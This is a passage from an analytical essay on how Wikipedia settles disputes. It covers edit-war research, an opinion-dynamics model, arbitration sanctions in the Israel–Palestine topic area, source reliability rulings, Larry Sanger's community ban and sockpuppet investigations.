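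In many articles, the five pairs of editors who reverted each other most accounted for more than half of the controversy score, M. The fighting spread widely only in the endless wars, where new editors replaced those who left. Discussion did not seem to calm disputes. On the English edition, articles with longer talk pages tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.54), and the longest exchanges were between people who hardly changed their minds. On the Hungarian edition, editors mostly skipped the talk page and fought in the article itself.

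These findings give premise 1 some support and limit its scope. The wording of a controversial article can depend on a few stubborn people, but very few articles are controversial by this measure.

### A model of editors sharing one text

It is hard to learn why some disputes end and others don't by reading talk pages, because every article has its own history. *Opinions, Conflicts and Consensus* (Török, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2012) uses a simple simulation instead. Each editor has an opinion x between 0 and 1, and the article has a position A on the same scale. For the dam, 0 might be an account that clears the operator and 1 an account that puts all the blame on it.

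An editor who finds the article too far from their own opinion changes it. One who finds it tolerable leaves it alone and is gradually persuaded by it. With ε for tolerance and μ for the size of each step, the rules are

if |x − A| > ε, then A becomes A + μ(x − A)

if |x − A| ≤ ε, then x becomes x + μ(A − x)

Suppose the article is at 0.2, the tolerance is 0.3 and μ is 0.1. An editor at 0.8 won't accept the article and moves it a tenth of the way toward their own opinion, to 0.26. An editor at 0.4 would have left the article at 0.2 and moved their own opinion a tenth of the way toward it, to 0.38. Editors also talk in pairs, and if their opinions differ by less than 0.2, both move to the midpoint. This tends to produce one large mainstream group and a small group near each extreme.

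If nobody joins or leaves, the editors always eventually reach a text that everyone can tolerate. There is always some chance that the editor whose opinion has the highest value will edit many times in a row and bring the article close enough to tolerate. That editor's opinion then moves slightly towards the article. Each such run narrows the range of opinions, and after enough runs everyone can tolerate the text. But when tolerance is low and edits are small, the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of editors, so a large group would not settle in any practical amount of time.

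The size of the edits also affects where the text ends up. At a tolerance of 0.075, small steps (μ = 0.2) keep the mainstream near the middle during that enormous wait. Larger steps (μ = 0.45) make the mainstream swing from one extreme to the other until the text settles near one of them. If the two extreme groups are the same size, which one it settles near is random. With more tolerance and still larger steps, the extreme groups drift towards the mainstream.

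Real articles attract newcomers, so Török and colleagues also replaced randomly chosen editors with newcomers holding random opinions. They set μ at 0.1 and replaced four editors per round, where a round has as many interactions as there are editors. At a tolerance of 0.47, one early conflict was followed by a long peace. At 0.46, short truces alternated with new conflicts. At 0.44, the conflict never ended. These patterns resemble the types that Yasseri and colleagues had found in real articles.

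The change from peace to war comes roughly where

newcomers per round × rounds the group needs to settle = 1

There is mostly peace if the editors can settle before the next newcomer arrives, but the edit war continues if newcomers arrive faster than that. Less tolerant editors take longer to settle, so fewer newcomers are needed to keep the war going. For a given number of newcomers, a large, established group of editors is no more likely to stay at peace than a small one. This fits the way a quiet article can become disputed when its subject gets into the news.

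Török and colleagues compared only the general shape of their model's curves with those of real articles. Later work made more use of data. *The dynamic nature of conflict in Wikipedia* (2014) also linked the level of conflict to tolerance, and found that the lengths of conflicts between peaceful periods followed a long-tailed distribution, with most short and a few extremely long. *Understanding and coping with extremism in an online collaborative environment* combined an extended version of the model with editing records from 13 language editions, and found that most of the statistical patterns were the same across languages.

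The model's weakest assumption is that editors who tolerate an article come to share its point of view. The most active people on the talk pages that Yasseri and colleagues read rarely changed their minds. Real disputes may end more often because people leave than because the article persuades them. The model also gives every editor the same tolerance and leaves out administrators and sources.

Even so, the model shows that a text can be stable without being accurate. It produces texts that last, though none of its variables represents when the operator learned of the crack. It also suggests that page protection that keeps new accounts from editing can end an edit war by reducing the flow of newcomers, whatever the text says at the time.

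### Whether argument makes articles better

Edit wars would matter less for premise 1 if the arguing tended to improve the result. Shi and colleagues tested this in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017). They estimated each editor's politics from whether they worked more on conservative or liberal subjects, then compared the quality of articles by politically mixed groups with that of articles by like-minded ones. A machine-learning model graded each article on Wikipedia's six-step quality scale, from "stub", a bare beginning, to "featured article". The researchers adjusted for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' average experience.

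Politically mixed groups of editors wrote better articles on politics, social issues and science. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, gives the proposed reason that editors who disagree debate longer and argue more, which pushes an article to present several points of view. The paper uses this to explain why political division among the Serbian edition's editors might have been a strength.

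The result is encouraging, but the grades don't measure accuracy. The grading model learned only from features of the article's content, and length strongly predicted a high grade, with odds ratios of about 34 to 57 in the published regressions. A long, well-organised article on the Varnholt Dam would get the same grade with "a month" as with "a day". Cause and effect are also uncertain, since people from both sides may prefer to work on articles that are already good.

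A 2015 experiment, reported in *Editorial Bias in Crowd-Sourced Political Information*, came closer to testing whether accurate statements survive. Researchers added true, cited facts, some flattering and some unflattering, to the biographies of US senators. On the pages of sitting senators, other editors removed the negative facts more often and more quickly than the positive ones. They showed no such preference on the pages of senators who had recently retired or died. The editors may have been cautious because Wikipedia is strict about negative claims about living people. Even so, the versions that lasted portrayed sitting senators more favorably than the evidence warranted.

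*Editorial governance under pressure* (Formisano, Hine and colleagues, 2026) examined edits to US politicians' pages during the 2024 presidential election. The study used a model to estimate how likely each edit was to be reverted, and the researchers classified more than 1,700 edits by hand. Editing and the estimated risk of a revert both rose sharply around major political events. Republicans' pages, especially Trump's, had more edits and a higher estimated risk of reverts than Democrats' pages.

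Only about 1% of the edits the researchers classified, or roughly 17, contained overt misinformation, and it was more often biased language than factual error. Editors reverted high-risk edits quickly, but problematic edits that looked less risky could stay up for long periods.

So Wikipedia's process seems to remove obvious falsehoods well but to be weaker against slant. That is a serious weakness if models pick up wording as readily as they did in Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, where the phrase "arrests for arson" spread a false story even when the figures beside it were right. But none of these studies compared the settled text of many disputes with evidence that emerged later, which would be the most direct test of premise 1.

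### The "Gaza genocide" article

The English edition's article on whether Israel has committed genocide in Gaza shows how the process handles a dispute about a single word. The article was titled "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza" until July 2024, when the community renamed it "Gaza genocide" after two months of debate. That November, editors added it to the edition's list of genocides.

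An article's title can use the common name for a subject without endorsing it, but this article's opening sentence made the claim directly. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) noted that by November 2025 the sentence described, without attribution, Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people". Editors call this speaking in Wikipedia's voice. The alternative is to attribute the claim, for example by writing that a UN commission has found that Israel committed genocide, and that Israel denies it.

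*Wikipedia co-founder joins editing conflict over the Gaza genocide page* reports that an administrator locked the page during an edit war on 28 October 2025, until 4 November or until editors had resolved their disputes. A snapshot taken on 1 November would have contained the locked version. On 2 November, Jimmy Wales posted a statement on the talk page objecting that the article said in Wikipedia's voice that Israel was committing genocide, a claim he called "highly contested", and asking for an immediate correction. Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the 'Gaza genocide' page?* (2025) initially reported that Wales had locked the page himself, then corrected this.

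Other editors criticised Wales's intervention. Being a founder gives him no right to decide what an article says, so he had to persuade them like anyone else. The case for the existing wording rests on the neutrality policy. The article cites a UN commission of inquiry, the International Association of Genocide Scholars, several human rights groups and many specialists in genocide and international law. On this reading of the policy, a government's denial shows that the accused disagrees, but it counts for less than research.

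Wales's side can appeal to the same policy, under which editors should not present seriously contested claims as fact. Some scholars and governments reject the description, and the International Court of Justice has not given a final ruling in South Africa's case against Israel. The two sides disagree about whose dissent makes a claim "seriously contested", and about how large a majority of experts must be before Wikipedia can state the majority's conclusion as fact. The policy sets no percentage, so editors have to decide.

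In December 2025, 43 organisations outside Wikipedia, including the Council on American–Islamic Relations (CAIR), objected to what they saw as an attempt to censor the article. Their letter (CAIR, 2025) argued that Wales was unfit to comment because he had called himself a strong supporter of Israel and received a $1 million award from Tel Aviv University, but neither fact affects whether he read the policy correctly.

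A year later, the opening sentence still uses the words that Semafor quoted. Further down, the introduction reports that Israel and its supporters deny committing genocide, and describes a growing scholarly consensus, which some academics and countries dispute. Someone who sees only the first sentence in a search result or a chatbot's answer will miss this disagreement.

The formal decision to rename the article helped settle the text, as did the number of editors willing to defend it. So did the rule that only accounts at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits may edit articles on the conflict. The wording has withstood an objection from the most famous person in Wikipedia's history. This is evidence against the idea that a few influential people can change a closely watched article at will, though a newcomer with a good argument would also find it hard to change one.

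Its survival doesn't show whether the description is correct. A final judgment from the court would provide only part of the outside check that premise 1 needs, because the court applies a strict legal test of intent, while some scholars define genocide more broadly. If the court ruled in Israel's favour, editors could still argue that the scholarly sources supported the existing sentence, and they would probably open another request for comment.

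## Rulings that cover a whole subject: arbitration and source bans

A request for comment usually decides one question in one article, but the English Wikipedia also has procedures that cover a whole subject. The Arbitration Committee can limit who may edit articles on the subject, and discussions about sources can rule out a newspaper or an organisation as evidence. These decisions affect which editors and sources are available in later disputes, though they don't change the text of articles directly. They bear on premise 2, that small groups can steer Wikipedia's process, because they are a defence against such groups, but such groups also have reason to try to influence them.

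### How the committee handles a case

Jimmy Wales created the Arbitration Committee in December 2003 to take over disputes that he had settled himself. At first he appointed its members after advisory elections. Experienced editors now elect them in annual secret ballots, usually for two-year terms. The committee had 15 members in October 2025. Newspapers often call it Wikipedia's supreme court, a comparison it rejects. Its members are volunteers, many of them known only by a username.

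Suppose Alder and Birch have fought over the Varnholt Dam for a year, the fight has spread to articles on other dams, and mediation has failed. Birch files a request for arbitration that names Alder and links to the edits in question. The arbitrators must normally wait at least 48 hours before accepting or declining it, under the procedures for clerks, the volunteers who handle the committee's paperwork. They can also settle the matter by motion, a direct vote without a full case. Wikipedia's *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment* page limits most statements to 500 words and 50 links to individual edits. If the arbitrators accept the case, Alder and Birch each get 1,000 words and 100 links for their evidence.

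After the evidence phase, participants suggest findings and remedies in a workshop. The arbitrators then vote on each finding and remedy separately, so they can agree that Alder misbehaved but disagree about the penalty. After the case closes, editors can ask the committee to clarify or amend the ruling, and sanctioned editors can appeal.

The committee judges conduct and leaves content to other editors. In the dam case, it would consider whether Alder had kept reverting, insulted Birch or misrepresented a source, but not whether the operator knew of the crack a month or a day before the collapse. Judging misrepresentation does involve some content, because the arbitrators have to compare the source with Alder's use of it. If the newspaper reported only that "staff" had seen a crack, and Alder cited it to show that the operator knew, they could sanction Alder without deciding when the operator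 found out.

In 2023, the committee took up the history of Jews in Poland after two historians, Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein, published an essay accusing a group of editors of distorting it. The arbitrators barred three editors from the subject and confirmed that manipulating sources is misconduct. They also tightened the rules on the kinds of sources that editors could use there, so a ruling on conduct also affected content.

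Law professors David Hoffman and Salil Mehra studied the committee's decisions for *Wikitruth Through Wikiorder* (2009). They found that the committee generally kept to its rule of ignoring content, and that the kind of misconduct it identified correlated with the remedy it chose.

Florian Grisel's *Canceling Disputes* (2023) argues that arbitration is affected by editors' social capital, meaning the connections and goodwill they have built up in the community. On this view, the committee often ends disputes by removing people without resolving the disagreement, and well-connected editors are better placed to avoid removal. A 2017 study found that factors such as an editor's nationality, activity and experience made little difference to decisions, while shortage of time affected the committee much more than it affects ordinary courts. The two results are compatible, since a very active editor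 can still have few connections. If Grisel is right, a group that wants to steer a subject would benefit from spending years building goodwill first.

### The committee's tools

Five restrictions matter most in disputes about politics:

- **Topic ban:** the editor may not edit on one subject anywhere on the site, including talk pages.
- **Site ban:** the editor may not edit the English edition at all.
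- **One-revert rule:** an editor may make only one revert on a page within 24 hours, where the ordinary limit is three.
- **500-edit and 30-day threshold:** only accounts at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits may edit on the subject. Wikipedia calls such accounts "extended confirmed".
- **Balanced editing restriction:** no more than a third of the editor's edits in any 30-day period may be on the subject.

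The wording of a topic ban determines how much it covers. In a 2022 case about coordinated editing by sceptics of the paranormal, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee barred one editor from writing about living people associated with, or of interest to, scientific scepticism, but not from writing about topics such as ghosts.

Topic bans usually apply to a subject "broadly construed", and editors argue about how broad that is. In March 2025, an editor with a topic ban from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict edited the biography of Antoinette Lattouf, an Australian journalist who had lost a radio job after posting about the war in Gaza. The editor said the edit concerned freedom of speech in Australia. Another editor replied that the ban covered it and warned them not to repeat it.

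The one-revert rule slows an edit war but still favours the larger side. It does give other editors more time to notice.

The edit threshold probably has the largest effect, because it excludes nearly everyone. It should also calm edit wars by reducing the flow of newcomers, as in the simulation by Török and colleagues. It blocks people who arrive from a social media campaign, but also some people who know the subject well. One editor on the committee's requests page in March 2026 said others had complained about that.

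The committee also designates some subjects as "contentious topics", where individual administrators can restrict editors or pages without waiting for a new case. One editor counted 23 of these in March 2026, including the Arab–Israeli conflict and Yasuke, an African man who served a Japanese warlord in the 16th century. Wikipedia's arbitration enforcement log records the restrictions. On 1 January 2025, for example, an administrator barred an editor from editing about the Arab–Israeli conflict after a discussion on the enforcement noticeboard.

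Small changes in definition can therefore affect many pages. On 28 February 2026, the day the US-Israeli war on Iran began, an editor asked the committee whether its restrictions on the Arab–Israeli conflict covered fighting between Israel and Iran, which is not an Arab country. Administrators began protecting pages before they got an answer. On 20 March an arbitrator confirmed that the restrictions covered the Iran–Israel conflict and anything broadly related to it, including the new war.

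### The Palestine–Israel case of January 2025

In late 2024, the committee took up its fifth case on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict since 2008. According to *Palestine-Israel articles 5* (Bri, 2024), a report for the volunteers' newspaper *The Signpost*, evidence closed on 14 December, the workshop would end a week later, and the arbitrators aimed to decide by 11 January. One participant submitted an analysis of 12 discussions about the article on Zionism as a "microcosm" of the whole subject's problems. The arbitrators were also considering a large amount of evidence that other editors could not see.

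According to The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors*, hundreds of users took part in the edit wars. In January 2025, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee barred eight editors from the subject. The newspaper classed six as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israel. The misconduct included repeated reverts, personal insults, misrepresenting sources, and closing a debate unilaterally to lock in a change. The six-to-two split depends partly on how many active editors each side had and whom people chose to report, so it does not show that the committee favoured one side's account of the conflict or that one side behaved three times as badly.

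The committee was divided on some of the penalties. Bri (2025), in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*, reported that the arbitrators voted 8–6 against banning one editor from the site. A majority then agreed on a suspended ban, which would let them remove that editor quickly by motion if there was further trouble.

The committee had applied the 500-edit and 30-day threshold to the conflict by 2015, although *The Times of Israel* reported it as a new restriction. In December 2024, a month before the ruling, the committee withdrew one editor's extended-confirmed status, so the editor could no longer edit on the conflict.

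The balanced editing restriction was new. Administrators can impose it on someone who focuses disproportionately on the conflict, even if that person has broken no rule. Only edits to articles, drafts and their talk pages count. An editor who makes 20 of these on the conflict in 30 days has to make at least 40 on other subjects. Minor edits, such as comma corrections, would be enough, so the restriction won't stop anyone determined, but it does mean that keeping an account only to fight about one subject takes more work.

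### Bans for organising elsewhere

The private evidence concerned editors who had allegedly organised outside Wikipedia. In December 2024, the committee sanctioned three people connected with a Discord chat channel run by the advocacy group Tech for Palestine. One received a site ban, another received a topic ban, and the third was the editor who lost extended-confirmed status. Early in 2024, the committee had banned three editors involved in a pro-Israel campaign, one of whom had directed the others to particular articles.

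The committee banned two more editors from the site on 25 April 2025, a decision covered in detail in Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025). It found that both had coordinated outside Wikipedia and had canvassed, meaning that they notified people about a discussion to influence its result. Only one of them appeared in a 244-page dossier on the Discord channel, and the committee based both bans on other evidence.

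The committee had missed that dossier for months. An anonymous source had emailed a download link, and one arbitrator didn't click on it, partly from caution and partly because the attachments seemed to contain the same material. Another arbitrator said that a couple of emails had got lost among thousands, and that the dossier added little because it mostly concerned people who had made a handful of edits or whom administrators had already blocked. Critics called the response slow and toothless. The missed email is better evidence that it was slow than that it was toothless. A volunteer committee with thousands of emails will overlook some, and an organised group can keep editing in the meantime.

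Site bans can be reduced on appeal. In May 2025, the committee replaced another editor's site ban with a topic ban from the Arab–Israeli conflict, according to Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee noticeboard.

### The bans of Iskandar323 and M.Bitton

In 2026 the committee banned two far more experienced editors, Iskandar323, with almost 50,000 edits, and M.Bitton, with more than 64,000. JNS's *Wikipedia banning two anti-Israel editors a ‘significant step,’ expert says* reports that the committee voted 7–5 in January to ban Iskandar323, who had repeatedly violated a topic ban from the conflict. The committee voted 12–0 to ban M.Bitton, effective 28 April. One arbitrator called M.Bitton's conduct "deeply corrosive to the collaborative environment". Both editors can appeal after a year.

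Accounts of the first ban differ. Pirate Wires, an American outlet that has campaigned against a group of editors it calls the "Gang of 40", described a unanimous vote in January, followed by procedural challenges and internal disputes that delayed the ban. Those disputes are more consistent with a committee split 7–5 than a unanimous one. *The Signpost* also dates the ban to January, the best-supported date, though the ban may not have taken effect immediately.

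The press coverage could also mislead readers about the second ban. *Indonesian editors, you shall return!* (Bri, Mitchsavl and colleagues, 2026) connected it to a case about the Maghreb, the part of north-west Africa that includes Morocco and Algeria. The committee also barred two other editors from that subject. The case probably began as a request headed "North Africa", filed on 14 March, which eight arbitrators had voted to accept and none to decline. The ban is not a ruling on M.Bitton's editing about Israel, though that editing may well have been as critics describe.

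Shlomit Lir, who wrote the INSS paper on "knowledge poisoning", told JNS that the bans reflected growing outside pressure as well as an "internal awakening". Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) also describes outside pressure on the committee, but as part of a campaign to expose and intimidate editors. Both sides believe that outsiders can influence arbitration, but neither has shown that pressure changed a particular vote. Iskandar323's violations of the topic ban would have been grounds for a sanction even without outside pressure.

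These bans are limited evidence against Grisel's argument. Both editors were banned despite having made tens of thousands of edits. But they had been editing for years by then, and a list of bans leaves out any well-connected editors whom nobody dared to report.

### Text that outlasts its author

Banning an editor doesn't remove what they wrote. If the committee banned Alder tomorrow, the claim that the operator had a month's warning would stay in the dam article until someone changed it, and any snapshot taken before then would include it. Lir told JNS that banning the two editors "does not repair the content contamination they left behind".

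The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, makes the same objection at length in *Damage Done* (2026). In March 2025 it had accused about 30 editors of coordinating against Israel. Israel National News' *ADL* (2026), a summary of the new findings, reports that ADL counted six editors with topic bans and three with site bans, and found that nobody had systematically reviewed their work. Across six prominent articles, including "Hamas", "Gaza war", "Zionism" and "October 7 attacks", 91% of one banned editor's work was still in place.

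ADL also reports that on 10 October 2023, three days after the Hamas attack on Israel, an editor moved most of the "Hamas" article's material on antisemitism, human shields and human rights abuses to a separate article, "Criticism of Hamas". The main article was getting nearly a million views a day, and far fewer people read the new one. The Yeshiva World's *ADL Says Anti-Israel Edits Remain Online Despite Bans On Editors Behind Them* (2026) describes another of ADL's examples, the removal that November of about 24,400 characters from the "Gaza war" article, including forensic evidence of atrocities committed on 7 October. The article now briefly mentions such acts as reported claims.

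How damning the 91% figure is depends on what ADL counted and on a comparison with other editors that neither news summary provides. Survival could mean the share of an editor's added words that remain, or the share of edits that nobody has reversed. These measures can differ widely for someone who mostly deletes or moves text. The figure would be unremarkable if 90% of the work of other experienced editors on the same pages also survives, but it would be an important finding if their work survives at half that rate.

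ADL's other main count also needs careful reading. ADL identified 19 accounts active on the subject, eight from its original list and 11 new ones, and examined 229 articles that at least two of them had edited. The 11 new accounts had made the latest edit on roughly six in ten of those articles. The latest edit may only correct a date in an article that hundreds of people wrote, but *Israel National News* equates it with the page's current text. The count does suggest that these accounts are very active on those pages, although ADL chose the pages because such accounts had edited them.

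A better measure would be how long disputed wording persists. ADL comes closer by counting at least 89 reverts that defended a sceptical framing in articles about sexual violence on 7 October. Reverts show that people fought for the wording, but not whether the sources supported it. The same number could come from a dozen editors enforcing a request for comment or from two editors ignoring one.

ADL also reports that coordinated activity by the original group of editors fell by about 95% after it published its 2025 investigation. If that is right, exposure and sanctions worked on that group, though ADL thinks the newer accounts have continued its work by subtler means. Premise 2 holds only if those means succeed. An editor who follows the rules and faces little opposition can succeed more easily than one who breaks them, so a quieter campaign might be harder to stop.

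Wikipedia's defenders have two replies. One is that any editor who meets the threshold can revise the text, and the revision history makes it easy to find by showing who wrote what. The Signpost (2024) made a similar point when answering complaints about anonymous administrators, describing Wikipedia as one of the most transparent major sites on the web. The other reply is that the committee has no mandate over content. If arbitrators deleted the work of everyone they banned, they would be deciding what articles say based on who wrote them, and would remove accurate, well-sourced passages along with bad ones. The rule that lets editors revert what a banned person adds in defiance of a ban does not cover earlier edits.

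The second reply is a good reason for the committee not to do the repair itself. The first is weaker in practice. An editor who wants to remove Alder's old sentence has to win an argument for changing settled text. The threshold keeps out most people who might help, and a volunteer also has to choose this job over work on any other article on the site. A banned editor's text can therefore last simply because nobody revises it, even though revision is allowed.

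Volunteers could review a banned editor's most consequential changes one at a time and open requests for comment on the doubtful ones. This would judge the text on its merits rather than by its author's conduct. The two editors banned in 2026 made over 110,000 edits between them, so the review would take a lot of work, but it could start with deletions from widely read articles.

The ADL wants the Wikimedia Foundation to audit the work, verify the identities of people who edit on sensitive subjects and end anonymous editing. Verification might make false accounts harder to run, but it would create a list of names that repressive governments could try to obtain.

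### Rulings on sources

Editors settle the general reliability of a source at the reliable sources noticeboard, a public page where anyone can ask whether a source is good enough for a particular claim. Most questions are narrow, such as whether a local newspaper is reliable on the engineering of the Varnholt Dam. When the same source keeps coming up, editors may open a request for comment on its general reliability, which an uninvolved editor closes.

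Wikipedia's list of "perennial sources" summarises recurring discussions about the reliability of particular sources. It classes sources as generally reliable, generally unreliable, or in between, where editors have to consider the circumstances. A harsher category, "deprecated", is for sources that editors should almost never use as evidence. The software can warn someone who tries to cite one. The British tabloid *Daily Mail* became the first prominent example in 2017. The classes are guidance, and even a generally unreliable source can sometimes be cited for its own opinion.

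Suppose editors who may never have heard of the dam decide that the newspaper Alder cited for "a month" is generally unreliable. Birch can then remove the sentence and link to the ruling, and Alder has to find another source. Other editors can do the same in every article that cites the newspaper. Models trained on later snapshots learn from the changed articles, although the newspaper's own pages may still be in their training data.

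A source ruling can therefore change text across a subject, which a ban cannot do. It can also affect far more articles than its participants have read.

In June 2024, such a discussion found ADL generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The closers cited evidence that it acted as a pro-Israel advocacy group and had published false or misleading statements about the conflict. The ruling also covered antisemitism where it overlaps with the conflict. Editors could still use ADL on other matters, such as extremist groups in the United States. An editor would now find it difficult to cite *Damage Done* in the article on Zionism, regardless of the quality of its data.

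ADL has a fair complaint about the process. After the January 2025 case, it said that several editors the committee had just sanctioned had taken part in the discussion that downgraded ADL. *The Times of Israel* quotes its chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, calling them "chief instigators" of a campaign against ADL. Misconduct elsewhere does not make an editor's argument about a source wrong, but if a few committed people supplied most of the evidence, others may have relied on a selective account. The natural remedy is a new discussion of the same evidence with different participants.

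The defence is that an encyclopedia has to decide which publications to trust, and should be able to distrust an advocacy group on the issue it campaigns about. This is more convincing if editors apply the same standard to groups on the other side. Checking whether they do would require a study of the whole list, because one controversial ruling isn't enough evidence.

Wikipedia editors can reclassify a source when it changes. In August 2026, The Wikipedia Flood (2026), an anonymous blog that accuses Wikipedia of bias against Israel, drew attention to a request for comment on whether CBS News was still reliable under Bari Weiss's leadership. The discussion had not yet reached a conclusion. A downgrade would affect the use of a major American broadcaster's reporting on almost every subject, so it would be a much bigger decision than one about an article's title.

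Source rulings are an obvious target for anyone trying to influence Wikipedia with little effort. Discussions about the best-known sources attract many participants, so an attempt to disqualify one will probably meet organised resistance. Obscure specialist publications may be more vulnerable, since few editors know enough to defend them.

### How departures change the content

Bans and source rulings can also change articles slowly by changing which editors stay. Political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argued in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023) that the English edition became more reliable this way. He wanted to explain why its treatment of fringe ideas such as pseudoscience and conspiracy theories had changed so much while its basic policies had stayed in place.

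The argument starts from an ambiguity in the neutral point of view policy. Early editors could read the policy as requiring them either to present each side sympathetically and let readers decide, or to follow the best sources and describe an idea as false if those sources did. An article on homeopathy, a form of alternative medicine, would look quite different under each reading.

Editors who favoured the second, stricter reading won some important early disputes. Their opponents then found it harder to get their text accepted, and many left or were banned. The remaining editors were more likely to support the stricter reading, so they won later disputes more easily, which made further departures more likely. Steinsson analysed how articles had changed, reconstructed the disputes behind the changes, and found that articles had moved from giving fringe ideas credence to challenging them.

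This supports one half of premise 1 and weakens the other. Wikipedia's process determined the text, since the same written policy produced different articles once different people applied it. But the result was more accurate, because scientific evidence about homeopathy gave one side better sources and the process favored better sources.

The same mechanism could work less well where experts disagree, or where the dispute is about emphasis. If editors rule out the sources that one camp relies on, its members will lose more arguments and some will stop editing. The other camp then has more votes in later discussions about sources. This can happen without anyone planning it or breaking a rule. The January 2025 bans removed people from both camps, but removing more from one than the other could still shift the balance. Measuring the effect would require following the subject's editors for years,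 including those who left without being sanctioned.

### The ban of Larry Sanger

Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder, has long argued that the site is no longer balanced. In 2026 he proposed a WikiProject (a group of editors who organise work on a shared interest) on "intellectual diversity". *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had campaigned for two years against what he saw as the site's lack of neutrality and against the noticeboard's rulings on sources. On 22 June, the community banned him from the site.

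Editors made this decision, not the Arbitration Committee. A large enough consensus of editors can ban someone after a discussion on an administrators' noticeboard, and an administrator closes the discussion and records the result. The closing administrator found a clear consensus that Sanger had canvassed outside Wikipedia, by asking his 90,000 followers on X to support his project, and that he was not there to help build the encyclopedia. Many participants also believed that he had called for "outing" administrators, which means revealing their real identities. Some had proposed barring him only from policy discussions, so that he could still edit articles, but that proposal did not win a consensus.

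Supporters of the ban considered it a matter of safety as well as fairness. One editor pointed out that repressive governments had jailed Wikipedia editors after learning who they were. Another said that Sanger had made credible threats to the encyclopedia and to individual volunteers.

His defenders disagreed. One longtime editor argued that the community had punished Sanger for what people thought he might do. The editor said that Sanger had only proposed ideas, that the outing claim was disputed, and that the community had easily defeated the one proposal he had tried to carry out. The editor thought a reprimand and a short ban for canvassing would have been enough. The editor also thought that accusations had grown as more people joined the discussion, and that administrators should have stopped this. The procedure was disputed too, and a second administrator had to reinstate the ban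 after a ten-hour interval that let the discussion run its required length.

The case for some sanction is strong, even on the defenders' account, because canvassing threatens the process that all these decisions depend on. If one in a thousand of Sanger's followers had joined a discussion, those 90 people would have been enough to swamp most requests for comment, and the closer would have had to sort through all their arguments. The case for a full ban depends more on the alleged calls for outing. Without those, a ban from policy discussions would have dealt with the canvassing and left one of Wikipedia's best-known critics free to correct its articles.

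## Sockpuppets and how they are caught

Larry Sanger appealed for supporters publicly and under his own name, so other editors could see where any new arrivals had come from. Someone who wants extra votes or reverts without revealing their source can create false accounts. These accounts matter for premise 2, that small groups can steer Wikipedia's process, because they let one person pose as a group.

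### Second accounts, recruited friends and paid editors

A sockpuppet is an account whose owner hides that they have another account, or that Wikipedia has banned them, in order to mislead other editors or escape a sanction. Suppose an administrator blocks Alder for edit warring over the Varnholt Dam, and Alder comes back as "Elm", supposedly a retired engineer who also thinks the operator had a month's warning. Even without the block, Alder could use Elm as a second voice in a request for comment, or to make three more reverts a day. But Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy applies limits per person, not per account, so Alder and Elm are allowed only three reverts a day between them.

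Wikipedia allows second accounts for many honest purposes. An editor may use one on public computers or to run a bot, and normally names the main account on the second account's user page. Editors can also keep the connection private, for example to write about a subject that would cause them trouble at home or at work, but they may not then use both accounts in the same discussion as if they were two people.

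A meatpuppet is a real person whom someone recruits to take their side. If Alder's brother registers an account because Alder asked him to, he isn't pretending to be anyone else, but the policy forbids the recruiting. Under a 2005 Arbitration Committee decision, editors who can't tell whether they are facing one person or several with the same habits may treat them as one. This is practical because the effect on a discussion is much the same, but it means a ruling against a set of accounts doesn't always establish that one person ran them all. Larger groups of people who plan their editing together are harder to deal with because each of them has a right to edit.

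An undisclosed paid editor takes money for editing and conceals it. Such an editor may have only one account and so not be a sockpuppeteer. In a 2013 scandal over Wiki-PR, a consulting firm, administrators blocked more than 250 accounts. The Wikimedia Foundation afterward changed its terms of use to require paid editors to disclose who is paying them.

Sockpuppetry and undisclosed paid editing often go together. In August 2015, after a two-month investigation, volunteers exposed a ring of accounts they named Orangemoody, after the first one they found. Administrators blocked 381 accounts. The people behind them looked for businesses and individuals whose articles Wikipedia had rejected or deleted, then demanded money to publish and protect the articles. Some posed as administrators. Editors deleted more than 200 articles that the accounts had created.

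### From a report to a block

If Birch suspects that Elm and Alder are the same person, Birch can file a case on a public page called Sockpuppet investigations. Wikipedia's *Guide to filing cases* requires evidence from the accounts' edits before anyone will investigate. Birch must not reveal who Alder is in real life.

Administrators and other experienced volunteers first compare the accounts' behaviour. They might notice that Elm restored Alder's sentence, cited the same newspaper feature and made the same odd mistake in the operator's name. The shared mistake is stronger evidence than the agreement, because anyone who had read the feature might agree with Alder, but two strangers are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

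Software could help with the comparison. *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024), a report by the think tank ISD, suggests grouping edits by meaning and looking more closely at accounts whose edits are extremely similar. It also warns that the records are too unstructured for software to do the whole job, so people still have to read user pages and old case files to work out who the main account belongs to. Any automated finding would also need to go to Wikipedia's own investigators.

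If the behaviour is suspicious enough, an editor with access to a restricted tool called CheckUser can examine private server records. These include the IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) that each account has edited from. The policy forbids "fishing", or checking accounts without a good reason to suspect them.

That rule protects privacy and makes a match more informative. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 pairs of unrelated accounts appear connected by chance. Comparing Alder with all of the roughly 40,000 contributors to the English edition would produce about 40 false matches. Comparing Alder only with Elm, whose edits had already aroused suspicion, would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one.

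A check shows only whether there was a technical link between two accounts when somebody looked, so it can't prove that they are unconnected. A link also doesn't prove that one person runs both accounts, since relatives and colleagues may share an internet connection. Wikipedia asks such people to declare it, and may treat them as one editor if they support each other in a dispute.

Administrators block confirmed sockpuppets indefinitely and decide case by case what to do about the main account. If CheckUser evidence confirms that someone has used sockpuppets at least twice more after an indefinite block, that person counts as banned from the site without a separate discussion. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, administrators who are in doubt should consult one another instead of blocking. This protects some innocent newcomers but lets some sockpuppets keep editing.

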